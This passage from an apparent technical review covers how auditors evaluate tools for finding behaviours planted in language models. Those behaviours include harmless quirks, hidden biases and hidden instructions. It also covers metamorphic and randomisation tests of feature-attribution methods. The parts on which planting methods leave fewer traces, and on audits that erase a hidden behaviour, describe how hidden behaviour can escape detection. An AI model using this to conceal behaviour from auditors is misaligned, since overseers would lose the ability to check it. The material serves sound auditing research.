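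Some real models are narrowly trained. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Is Different*, point out that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data, and that a future scheming model might show signs of scheming even in unrelated contexts. An auditor who suspects either has good reason to look for traces, but a tool that finds them may not find behaviours that leave none.

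### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

If traces make planted behaviours easier to find, two models with the same behaviour could get very different scores. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models to measure these differences. They used two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and three harmless behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in any discussion of the military.

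Six of the seven training methods start from a finished model. They use example conversations, invented documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The preference pairs are used for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour an answer with the planted behaviour over another answer to the same prompt. The seventh method, integrated DPO, reruns the preference stage of OLMo's own training after altering some of the data to fit the behaviour. It is meant to approximate how a model might acquire such a behaviour during normal development.

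The researchers also trained 96 student models to imitate the answers of a teacher model that already had the behaviour. OLMo students always had Gemma teachers and vice versa, because models with a common origin can pass on traits through patterns that have no visible connection to those traits.

A model that mentions submarines constantly is easier to catch than one that rarely does, so the researchers tried to equalise the strength of each behaviour across models. They measured how often each one appeared in answers to 435 relevant prompts, and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the rates were similar. Nearly all the models were within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. In the OLMo models, the baking behaviour appeared in about 23% to 31% of answers, the Italian one in 9% to 15% and the submarine one in 75% to 81%. The original OLMo already showed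 the Italian preference 3% of the time, so the small increase made the Italian models a hard test for any tool.

Two further checks tested whether a behaviour was obvious in other ways. In the models in the main analysis, it appeared in at most 1% of answers to unrelated prompts. An investigator who saw only ordinary answers to such prompts usually learned almost nothing, except with the OLMo submarine models trained on documents. The researchers left those models out of the main results, along with their Gemma counterparts and the students of both.

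### Lower scores for integrated and distilled models

The table gives the average accuracy of investigators who relied on an activation oracle. The oracle described how each model's activations on unrelated prompts differed from the original model's, and the investigator had to identify the behaviour from these descriptions.

| Models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
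| All students of trained models | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models given DPO after training | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO models | 4.8% |

A developer who tested an activation oracle only on students of DPO models would conclude that it hardly works. If they tested it on a more typical set of models, with the same behaviours planted at about the same strength, they would find it moderately useful.

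Steering with the activation difference gave a similar result, with integrated models at or near the bottom for every behaviour. Results from the logit lens varied even more. At OLMo's last layer, words related to submarines received 69% of the probability in the model trained on unmixed conversations and 3% in the integrated one. Yet the integrated model mentioned submarines slightly more often, in 81% of relevant answers compared with 75% for the unmixed model. The Jacobian lens, a variant that corrects for changes in how a model represents information from layer to layer, gave much the same pattern. On the Italian models, however, the integrated version was not near the bottom with the logit lens. SAE results were barely above noise on all the Gemma models tested.

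Changing the order of the training data made little difference, though the researchers checked this only for the baking behaviour, which was hard to find anyway. The source of the data mattered more. When they replaced the submarine data with newly generated text and matched the strength again, the tools generally did worse. The ranking of training methods also changed between OLMo and Gemma, so a tester can't apply a fixed correction to scores from one method.

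Szablewski and colleagues suggest that students are harder to interpret because they learn from a teacher's ordinary style of answer, not from the unnatural texts that trained the teacher. That would explain the result, but they did not test it. Students are also narrowly fine-tuned, so a tool's low score on a student shows that the task is harder, not necessarily that it is more realistic. Integrated DPO is arguably more realistic, but it still alters only one stage of training.

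### Why mixing worked in one study and not the other

Szablewski and colleagues made eight comparisons between mixed and unmixed OLMo models. Mixing in unrelated data substantially lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four, so it did not reliably hide a behaviour in these comparisons.

Matching behaviour strength may explain why Szablewski and colleagues' results conflict with those of Minder and colleagues. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, models trained on more diluted data held the false facts less firmly. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the behaviour was equally common in mixed and unmixed models, which could also have restored the traces.

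A later result supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues, who trained the biased medical models, applied the Patchscope test to 19 of the OLMo models. In the baking model trained on unmixed documents, 22.5% of the words decoded from δ were relevant to baking, compared with 25.2% in the mixed version. Mixing did reduce weaker traces. In the Italian model trained on documents, for example, the share of relevant words fell from 4.6% to 0.3%. Mixing is worth trying, but a tester has to check whether it reduced the trace.

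### Damage that a behaviour rate does not reveal

A model can show the planted behaviour at the right rate and still be abnormal in other respects. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, compared released models with their originals. Most kept their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But they followed instructions less well, and nearly all became less consistent in their preferences.

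One of the smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model. An AuditBench developer replied that the team had deliberately trained these models without reasoning and had based its main results on the Llama models. Another reader thought it was too strong to call the models "fried", since they were still reasonable assistants with conspicuous habits. The damage matters most in tests where an investigator has to question the model.

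Wang and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid test model. The behaviour must appear when, and only when, its trigger is present. The model must keep its general capability, which they measure with MMLU, tests in the relevant field and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions graded by another model. Its outputs and activations must also look natural. They measure how natural the activations look by the share of words decoded from δ that reveal the training subject. For reasoning, a judge tries to tell the model's solutions to maths problems from the original model's. If the judge is right a fraction d of the time, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1. The score is therefore 1 if the judge can only guess (d = 0.5) and 0.5 if the judge is right three times in four.

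Wang and colleagues examined 80 of Pando's car-buying models, all trained to answer with a bare "yes" or "no". On average, the models kept 86% of the original model's MT-Bench score, but only 47% of its score for natural reasoning. When they planted the same 80 rules using DPO instead, the averages rose to about 94% and 88%, and each model still followed its rule at least 95% of the time.

### Whether damage makes tools look weaker

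Wang and colleagues compared these scores with how well each tool revealed the behaviour in 19 of the OLMo models from the *Lottery* study. The logit lens did better on models that were closer to the original. Its performance had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, 0.61 with MT-Bench and 0.58 with natural reasoning. One would expect the opposite if artificial training always made a behaviour easier to read.

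These correlations hold only when the logit lens is used on a model's own activations, without subtracting the original model's. The table shows that they disappear for the other tools.

| Tool | MMLU | MT-Bench | Natural reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, raw activations | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Activation oracle, raw activations | −0.31 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Activation oracle, difference from original | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.05 |

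For the logit lens on activation differences, the correlation was 0.16 with MMLU and 0.01 with MT-Bench. With so few models, none of the correlations for these other tools is distinguishable from zero.

Even the large correlations are hard to interpret. DPO models scored higher than models trained by imitation on both capability and the logit lens, and Wang and colleagues find that this difference between the groups accounts for most of the correlation. DPO might make a behaviour more readable for reasons unrelated to preserving capability. The readings were also tiny. In the best submarine model, relevant words, which included "rail" and "defenders", received less than 0.1% of the probability. Szablewski and colleagues had judged raw readings at the same layer to be no better than noise.

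Pando offers a stronger test because it compares two models with the same rule. The logit lens tended to improve most where retraining most improved a model's capability. Changes in the four capability and naturalness scores explained 25% of the variation in the logit lens's gains, beyond what the depth of the decision tree explained. One model usually rejected BMWs, and when it said no, the logit lens ranked "BMW" about 23rd among its words before retraining and about 8th after. The investigator's accuracy rose from 56% to 76%.

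Comparing retrained pairs was necessary because comparing the original Pando models with each other would have been misleading. Among the original models, those with better general ability were easier for almost every investigator, including one that saw only ten of the model's answers and never chatted with it, so chat ability could not have helped that investigator. This happened because simple rules are easier to discover and also do less damage to general ability when planted. The link disappeared once Wang and colleagues adjusted for how well a single field could predict the answers. Comparing two models with the same rule removes most of this problem, although complicated rules might still produce larger changes in both scores.

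Even so, damage doesn't affect every test result the same way. Changes in capability and naturalness explained almost none of the change in results for plain gradients. Among the medical models with the racial bias, more capable versions gave more informative Jacobian-lens readings, with a correlation of 0.49 between accuracy on medical questions and relevant words in the readings. Among those with the gender bias, versions with better chat quality gave less informative readings, with a correlation of −0.40.

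### Traces and damage can occur separately

Planting can make tools look better or worse than they are. Claims of both effects are compatible because the two faults do not have to occur together, as the OLMo baking models clearly show. An MT-Bench score has a margin of error of about half a point.

| Training method | Behaviour rate | MT-Bench | Decoded words that reveal baking |
|---|---|---|---|
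| None (original model) | 3% | 5.3 | 0% |
| Integrated DPO | 31% | 5.6 | 0% |
| Conversations, mixed | 29% | 3.9 | 0% |
| Documents, unmixed | 23% | 5.2 | 22.5% |
| Documents, mixed | 24% | 5.2 | 25.2% |

Training on documents left a clear trace and did little damage, so a tool that compares a model's activations with those of the original has an advantage on the document-trained models. Training on mixed conversations left no trace that this method could detect, but it damaged the model, which puts an investigator who relies on conversation at a disadvantage.

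One model can also have both faults, conversing worse than the original and revealing its hidden behaviour. The Arcadia team sampled 18,584 answers from the Qwen models that had learned their AuditBench behaviours from invented documents. In 15.2% of the answers, the models mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, a fictional AI system and company from those documents. The team examined 300 of these answers and judged 41% to be complete non-sequiturs. About half of the non-sequiturs also described the model's hidden behaviour as an established fact.

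The evidence that planting makes tools look better than they are is stronger than the evidence that it makes them look worse. Minder and colleagues found a large gap, 91% to 39%, and activation oracles did much worse on the integrated models, which are probably the most realistic. But readable traces may not explain all of that difference. Across the 19 OLMo models, activation oracles did somewhat worse when activations looked more natural (a correlation of −0.30), but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The evidence that planting makes tools look worse comes almost entirely from the logit lens, which did poorly on both AuditBench and Pando. Pando's results may therefore somewhat understate how well the logit lens works.

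### Merging a model back toward the original

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over imitation, followed by a merge. Each weight in the final model is an average of its value before and after planting:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_planted

If planting changes a weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and q is 0.8, the merged weight is 0.58. Merging leaves the planted model unchanged at q = 1 and removes the planted behaviour at q = 0.

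The method works if moving the model slightly back towards the original preserves the planted behaviour while reducing the damage. In one model biased towards aggressive treatment of young patients, the behaviour was as common at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and fell below the required rate only at q = 0.6 and lower. Moving towards the original raised the model's relative accuracy on medical questions from 0.82 to as much as 0.97.

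Most of the average improvement came from DPO rather than merging. For the age bias, models trained by imitation kept 74% of the original model's accuracy on medical questions, DPO models kept 88% and merged models kept 92%. For the racial bias, merging made no further difference to accuracy. It is also unclear whether merging would remove a readable trace. Merging should shorten δ without changing its direction much, and Minder and colleagues' method rescales δ before reading it. The medical models offer no test of this because they had almost no trace to begin with.

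Wang and colleagues also advise against mixing in chat data by default. It made the medical models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the models copied the formatting of the added data. With one chat dataset, the share of reasoning in bullet points rose from 1.5% in the original to 11.1%. Web text, which Minder and colleagues used, can also harm a model's performance, and a few Pando models trained with it lost more than a third of their MT-Bench score. A tester should therefore mix in other data only when there is a trace to remove, and then measure the effect on the model.

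### What a fair planted test must report

Wang and colleagues list eleven earlier projects that built models with planted behaviours. All of them reported how often the behaviour appeared, but none fully measured general chat ability. A fair report should include both, along with how natural the model's reasoning and activations are, and should give the same measurements for the original model. The behaviour rate should cover prompts with and without the trigger, and it should be similar in any models whose results are compared.

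Researchers should report results separately for each planting method. An average over fourteen behaviours planted in two ways still covers only two methods, and the *Lottery* results suggest that the choice of method can change a tool's score severalfold. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including integrated models where possible, and students of DPO models as a hard case that is cheaper to produce.

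The report should also state whether the tool had access to the original model, because comparing activations with the original's generally made the behaviour easier to find, and an auditor may not have a suitable earlier version. The report also needs a noise estimate. Szablewski and colleagues estimated noise by judging each model's results against the wrong behaviour. For instance, they checked how often an oracle's descriptions of an Italian-food model seemed to be about submarines.

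A tester could separate the planted behaviour from the subject of the training by adding a second model, trained in the same way on accurate baking advice. A tool that reports "baking" for both models has detected the subject, but it has not found the planted behaviour unless it can also tell which model gives false advice.

Finally, the tester should measure the behaviour again if the audit itself changes the model. In *Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work* (2026), Basani, Tan and Li studied an auditing method that fine-tunes a model to report honestly on itself. They applied it to models that follow a hidden instruction and found that the extra training can erase the hidden behaviour. The audit then looks successful even though the model no longer has anything to hide.

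## Metamorphic testing: relations that explanations should obey

Planting a behaviour takes extra training, which can leave traces in a model or damage it. A metamorphic test works on the model as it is. The tester runs an explainer on two or more related cases and checks whether the explanations satisfy an expected relation. Choosing the relation is difficult because some that sound obvious do not hold even for a perfect explainer.

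### From a source case to a verdict

Suppose a model predicts an ice-cream shop's sales as 2t + h, where t is the temperature in Celsius and h is the number of hours the shop is open. In the source case, the tester uses an attribution method to compare a 20°C day with a baseline day at 10°C, and temperature gets a score of 2 × (20 − 10) = 20. In the follow-up case, the tester rewrites the model to take Fahrenheit and converts the temperatures to 68°F and 50°F. The weight on temperature is now 10/9, so the score should still be 10/9 × (68 − 50) = 20.

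The relation is that the two scores are equal. Some methods estimate their scores by random sampling and give slightly different results each time, so the tester sets a tolerance a little above that sampling error. If the scores differ by more than the tolerance, the tester records a violation.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this property affine scale invariance. An explainer that always used zero as its baseline would violate it, because the score would be 2 × 20 = 40 in Celsius and about 76 in Fahrenheit. The test would reveal this fault even if nobody knew the right score.

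A relation does not have to be an equality, and the follow-up case may depend on the first output. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic Relation Generation*, give the example of a search engine. If a search returns some pages from British sites, repeating it for British sites only should return at least those pages. Similarly, testers often run an explainer and then change the feature that scored highest. They can also change the model's weights instead of the input, as in randomisation tests.

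According to Spieker and colleagues, Fan and colleagues were among the first to apply metamorphic testing to explainers. They examined how explanations for object detectors changed when they inserted objects into images, removed objects or altered the background. If a detector still finds the same bird against a new background, we can expect the heat map for the bird to stay the same only if the detector ignores the background. If a network recognises birds partly by the branches they sit on, the heat map should change when the branch is removed.

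### Five relations for equally accurate models

Spieker and colleagues test attributions for tables of data, where they can change one feature at a time. Let Δᵢf be the change in the output when feature i rises by a fixed amount δ and the others stay the same:

Δᵢf = f(x + δeᵢ) − f(x)

where eᵢ is 1 for feature i and 0 for the rest. Let sᵢ(f) be the size of this change, let aᵢ be the size of the feature's attribution, ignoring its sign, and let top(f) be the feature with the largest attribution.

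| Relation | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | aⱼ > aₖ ⇒ sⱼ(f) > sₖ(f) | Changing a higher-scoring feature moves the output more |
| Agreement | top(f) = top(g) = i ⇒ Δᵢf and Δᵢg have the same sign | If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both outputs in the same direction |
| Divergence | top(f) = j, top(g) = k, j ≠ k ⇒ sⱼ(f) > sⱼ(g) and sₖ(g) > sₖ(f) | If the top features differ, each model is more sensitive to its own than the other model is |
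| Irrelevance | aᵢ ≈ 0 ⇒ f(x + δeᵢ) ≈ f(x) and E(f, x + δeᵢ) ≈ E(f, x) | Changing a feature that scores near zero barely alters the output or the explanation |
| Proportionality | s₁(f)/s₂(f) ≈ a₁/a₂ | For the two highest-scoring features, the changes in output have the same ratio as the scores |

Agreement and divergence compare different models because many models often fit the same data about equally well but seem to rely on different features. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. To study it, Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on each of two datasets, using six model families that ranged from linear regression to neural networks. One dataset has 20,640 samples of California house values with eight features each, and the other has quality scores for 1,599 red wines with 11 chemical measurements each.

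They kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 27 models for wine and 16 for housing. The housing models were all built by boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. They then used SHAP and LIME to explain each model's predictions on 50 inputs, and scored random attributions for comparison.

| Violations | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
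|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Agreement | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Divergence | 76% | 72% | 66% | Almost no cases |
| Irrelevance | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Proportionality | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The ranking test compares only the top feature with the bottom one, which should be the easiest comparison to get right. A random ranking would get it wrong about half the time. Across all features, the rank correlation between attributions and changes in output was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on the housing data, and about 0.3 for both on the wine data. For random attributions, it was about zero.

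The divergence relation applied to at most 12% of comparisons between models, and to fewer than 1% for LIME on wine, because most pairs had the same top feature. Where it did apply, the violation rate was close to chance. If explanations were unrelated to sensitivity, each of the two inequalities would hold about half the time, and if the inequalities were also independent, both would hold about a quarter of the time, giving a violation rate of about 75%. Spieker and colleagues suggest that when equally good models get different explanations, the difference is often due to the explainer rather than the models.

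### A correct explainer that breaks the relations

That conclusion depends on a correct explainer satisfying the relation. Suppose f = 3x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each has a mean of 0, and the input is x = (1, 4). With neither feature known, the expected output is 0. Learning that x₁ = 1 raises it by 3 and learning that x₂ = 4 raises it by 4, in either order, so the exact Shapley values are 3 and 4 in both the observational and the interventional versions. But adding 0.1 to x₁ raises f by 0.3, while adding 0.1 to x₂ raises it by only 0.1. Because x₂ has the higher score but the smaller effect, a correct explainer violates the ranking relation.

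Here x₂ is far from its average, and its Shapley value measures the effect of that whole distance. Changing x₂ slightly shows only the slope, which is shallow.

The same function breaks the proportionality relation, since the scores of x₂ and x₁ have a ratio of 4 to 3 but the changes in output have a ratio of 1 to 3. It also breaks the irrelevance relation at x = (0, 4), where x₁ equals its mean and so has a Shapley value of 0, yet adding 0.1 to it changes the output by 0.3. The divergence relation fails when f is compared with g = 2.9x₁ + 0.7x₂ at (1, 4). The Shapley values for g are 2.9 and 2.8, so its top feature is x₁, while the top feature for f is x₂. The relation requires g to be more sensitive to x₁ than f is, but the slope in x₁ is 2.9 for g and 3 for f.

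Such violations need not be rare. If both features follow a standard normal distribution, x₂ is more than three times as far from zero as x₁ for about 20% of inputs, and exact Shapley values break the ranking relation on all of them. With weights of 10 and 1 instead of 3 and 1, the figure is about 6%. Violation rates like those for ranking could therefore occur without any fault in SHAP, although these figures are not estimates for the wine and housing models.

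LIME's fitted weights for f are slopes in the ratio 3 to 1, so LIME would pass the ranking test at (1, 4). The relations therefore favour explainers that measure slopes, which may partly explain why LIME did better than SHAP on proportionality in the housing data.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves something much more general. It covers methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values have both properties. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, then for any set of scores and any behaviour close to x, some model in the class has both. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about that local behaviour. The theorem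 gives

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so a rule that is guaranteed to catch 80% of the cases it is meant to catch can't be guaranteed to clear more than 20% of the others. Guessing does as well. SHAP's correlation of 0.63 on housing is a fact about those models and inputs, and its definition doesn't guarantee anything similar elsewhere.

A violation counts as a fault only if the relation follows from the explainer's own definition. This is the normal rule in software testing, where Li and colleagues say metamorphic relations express necessary properties of the program under test. Spieker and colleagues caution that a violation does not necessarily mean the explainer has failed, only that the result needs further analysis. For the irrelevance relation, they suggest that every feature may matter to some degree, which a ranking can't show, and that a low-ranked feature may act through interactions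 with others. Elsewhere they describe a violation as a sign of an unreliable explainer, but the counterexample shows that this claim is too strong.

The five relations are still worth testing if people will use the scores to choose small changes. Someone who read the scores of 3 and 4 as advice to adjust x₂ first would choose the less effective change, even though the explanation was correct.

### Relations that follow from the definition

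Sundararajan and Najmi state several properties precisely enough to test. These properties hold for baseline Shapley values, in which a feature outside the coalition takes its value from a fixed baseline b. In the table, aᵢ is the signed attribution.

| Relation | Condition | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Unused feature | Changing feature i never changes f | aᵢ = 0 |
| Symmetry | Swapping features i and j never changes f, and xᵢ = xⱼ and bᵢ = bⱼ | aᵢ = aⱼ |
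| Linearity | A model is the sum of f and g | E(f + g, x) = E(f, x) + E(g, x) |
| Rewriting | f and g give the same output for every input | E(f, x) = E(g, x) |

Testing a relation where its conditions don't hold can produce false violations. For f = x₁ + x₂ at (2, 2), a baseline of (0, 0) gives both features a score of 2. With a baseline of (0, 1), the correct scores are 2 and 1, and a tester who forgot the condition on the baseline b would record a false violation of symmetry. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the same function to distinguish two versions of symmetry. The weak version applies only to inputs that stay the same when the features are swapped, such as (2, 2), while the strong version applies to every input, so the scores for (4, 1) should be those for (1, 4) in reverse order.

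*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) tests a wider range of symmetries, using models whose output stays the same when the input is transformed in certain ways. For example, if shifting an image doesn't change the output, the heat map should shift with the image. Some methods failed. Methods that use a baseline were guaranteed to pass only if the transformation also left the baseline unchanged. Shifting leaves a plain black image unchanged, for example, but not a photograph.

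Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients to predict the progress of the disease over a year. The model used three of the ten features. Baseline Shapley values were zero for the seven unused features, but observational Shapley values were not. Nonzero values for unused features aren't a fault in a method meant to be true to the data.

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) built a version of this test for images. They arranged four pictures in a 2 × 2 grid and altered the network so that its score for the top-left picture could not depend on the other three. For the bottom-right, they used a picture of the same class of object as the top-left one, to catch explainers that highlight anything resembling the class.

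Integrated gradients and the other gradient methods gave the disconnected pictures no credit. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in output, also passed. Grad-CAM highlighted both pictures of the class because it weights internal features by gradients averaged over the whole image. RISE covers random parts of the image, and its heat maps were noisy because irrelevant pixels can share credit with relevant ones visible at the same time.

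Grad-CAM's formula does not guarantee zero credit for unused pixels, so a program that violates this relation may still implement the formula correctly. The fault is in the method itself, because people read its heat maps as showing which parts of an image affected the score, and that reading requires unused pixels to get zero credit.

### Rewriting the same function

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls the rewriting relation implementation invariance. It lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy it, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) among those that don't. But several programs go by the name SHAP, and one of the most popular doesn't satisfy it.

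*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) constructs two decision trees that make the same prediction for every input. Both predict 10 if x₁ and x₂ are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. One tree tests x₁ first and the other tests x₂ first. Of the 2,500 training examples, 500 are low on both features, 1,500 are high on both, and 250 are in each of the two groups where one feature is low and the other is high.

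The input to explain is low on both features. Path-dependent TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for trees, needs to estimate the output when only x₁ is known. In the tree that tests x₁ first, it follows the branch for low x₁ and averages over the 750 examples there:

(500 × 10 − 250 × 5) / 750 = 5

In the other tree, it meets the unknown x₂ first. It therefore follows both branches and weights them by their sizes, 750 and 1,750:

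(750 × 10 − 1,750 × 5) / 2,500 = −0.5

The estimates for x₂ alone differ in the same way, with the two trees reversed. As a result, x₁ gets a score of 4.25 in one tree and −1.25 in the other, although its exact interventional Shapley value is 1.5 in both.

The widely used tree-model libraries XGBoost and LightGBM include this version of TreeSHAP. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes another pair of equivalent trees, whose top-ranked features differ over a non-negligible part of the data. This matters in lending because American lenders must tell declined applicants the main factors in the decision. With this explainer, the stated factors could depend on the order of the tests inside a tree, even though that order has no effect on who gets a loan.

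LRP fails for a similar reason. It works backwards from the output, dividing the credit at each step of the computation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines a version for transformers that splits credit equally between two multiplied numbers. For example, y = x₁x₂x₃ equals 24 at (2, 3, 4). If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, then x₃ gets 12 and the others get 6 each, but if it computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets the 12 instead.

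They confirmed this by computing the matrix products of a small attention network, which classifies images of digits, in two equivalent orders. The LRP scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores. They left out softmax because ordinary attention can't be reordered this way. LRP did well on the grid test, but Rao and colleagues point out that someone could make it fail by building an equivalent network in which credit flows through the disconnected pictures.

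The rewriting relation applies only to methods that explain a model's function. A method that explains the mechanism should tell Clock and Pizza networks apart. To test circuit discovery, a tester could use a narrower rewrite that renumbers the neurons in a layer and moves their weights with them. This changes neither the function nor the mechanism, so the method should return the same circuit under the new numbers. The rewrite takes little compute even on a very large model, but it requires access to the weights.

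### Why a pass is weak evidence

An explainer that gives every feature a score of zero satisfies all four relations that hold for baseline Shapley values, but it fails completeness because the scores don't add up to the change in output. An explainer that divides that change equally among all the features satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and rewriting, and fails only the unused-feature test.

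Equal scores can also occur in practice. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if no two patients in the diabetes data share a value on any feature, any single value identifies the patient. Whichever feature joins first then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives all ten features the same observational score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this.

LIME's results on the wine models may be a milder case. LIME gave all 27 models the same top feature on almost every input, even though the models came from two families. SHAP's top features differed in 12% of comparisons. With almost no disagreements to test, LIME got a perfect score on the version of the divergence measure that counts all pairs. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature really dominates in all the models or LIME hides differences between them.

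Random attributions are too weak a baseline to settle this. A program that returned one fixed ranking, based on which features predict wine quality in the data, could beat them on the ranking relation without using any of the models. A better check would add a model that ignores LIME's usual top feature. If LIME still ranked that feature first, the explanation would be wrong.

Two methods can also pass the same test and disagree with each other. Leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time and records the change in output, satisfies the rewriting relation exactly, as integrated gradients does, but their scores on the digit network had a correlation of −0.37. Leave-one-out is not a test oracle, although You et al. treat it as the reference. For y = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), it gives each input a score of 24, because setting any one of them to zero makes the output zero.

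Adding relations rules out more methods, and a strong enough set leaves only one. Sundararajan and Najmi give such a set for baseline Shapley values. A program that satisfied all of its relations for every model and input would have to compute exactly those values, though a tester can check only some cases. Even if the program does compute them, the user might need something else, such as the slopes of 3 and 1 in the counterexample.

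### Explanations written in words

A tester can check written explanations, which have no scores to compare, by looking for contradictions among a model's answers. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) does this for language models that explain fixes to faulty code, using a form of argument inspired by debates and oral examinations. Contradictions are more likely when the original explanation is wrong. However, a model may also contradict itself after a correct explanation, so a contradiction is evidence of an error rather than proof.

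A model's explanations can also be consistent but false. Each Pando model that gave false reasons took them all from a single decision tree, so its reasons could agree across inputs. Finding such errors requires a relation between the explanation and the model itself. For example, a tester could change a model's awareness that it is being tested and check whether the explanation changes to match.

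## Tests with randomised models and randomised explainers

Metamorphic tests can change the model as well as the input. The most drastic change is to replace a network's learned weights with random numbers. If an explainer still gives the same explanation, it was not describing anything the network had learned. This is a negative control, a test in which the effect under study should disappear.

### Destroying the weights or the labels

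In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this control to saliency maps, which are heat maps for image classifiers. In cascading randomisation, they randomised the layer nearest the output and recomputed the heat map, then did the same with the layer below, and so on down to the input. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large photograph classifier. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the rest as trained, to see which layers each map depended on.

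In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorised its answers and does no better than chance on new images. If a heat map for a CT scan is the same whether the network learned from real diagnoses or shuffled ones, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

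"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares two maps by the rank correlation of their pixel scores, with and without their signs, and by two measures of visual similarity. SSIM is a standard index of how alike two images look, and HOG compares the directions of their edges.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score for that pixel | Map changes |
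| Grad-CAM | Gradients at the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, but with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The previous two multiplied together | Almost no change |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient × input | Gradients multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |

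The result in the last row depends on the measure. The rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised if signs were included, but stayed high without them, and a person could still make out the bird in the unsigned picture.

### Why a random network can give a sensible map

Suppose an image of a handwritten digit has two background pixels with brightness 0 and two stroke pixels with brightness 1 and 0.8. If the trained network's gradients for these pixels are 0.3, −0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, multiplying them by the input gives 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.16. Random gradients of −0.4, 0.7, −0.5 and 0.3 give 0, 0, −0.5 and 0.24. The stroke stands out both times because multiplying any gradient by the background's brightness of 0 gives 0.

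The architecture can have a similar effect. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one small random filter across an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby results were positive. That pattern is the same throughout a flat patch and changes at an edge, so the heat map looks like the output of an edge detector. People can easily mistake a bird's outline in the heat map for evidence that the network recognised the bird.

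### The verdict depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that a correct explainer could fail these tests. Many of the standard test images contain little besides the object that determines the label. A random network may also respond mainly to that object, in which case the correct maps for the trained and random networks would be similar.

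They therefore designed tasks in which the architecture alone could not produce the right map. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label was always the object from a chosen group of five classes, in this case the espresso. A network trained on this task should use the espresso and ignore the baboon, while a random network should favour neither. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. The plain gradient also passed.

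For ordinary handwritten digits, they considered two tasks. One was to name the digit, and the other was to say whether the image was missing its bottom half. They defined the effect of training on the map for an image x as an average over tasks t:

effect = Σ P(t | x) × (map after training on t − map for the random network)

If both tasks are equally likely and half the images in the second are incomplete, a complete digit comes from the first task with probability 2/3 and from the second with probability 1/3. With guided backpropagation, the difference is close to zero for the first task but large for the second, so the average is not zero.

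One such case is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights. It does not make the method's maps of ordinary photographs more useful, because those still look much the same for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld also rely largely on comparing example maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. More broadly, Yona and Greenfeld conclude that a carefully designed check may be so easy to pass that it cannot distinguish between methods.

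The test result can also depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four methods on three detectors and judged by eye how much each map changed. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5 and the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1. EfficientDet-D0 has none of the units at which guided backpropagation discards negative values, so the method works like the plain gradient on that detector.

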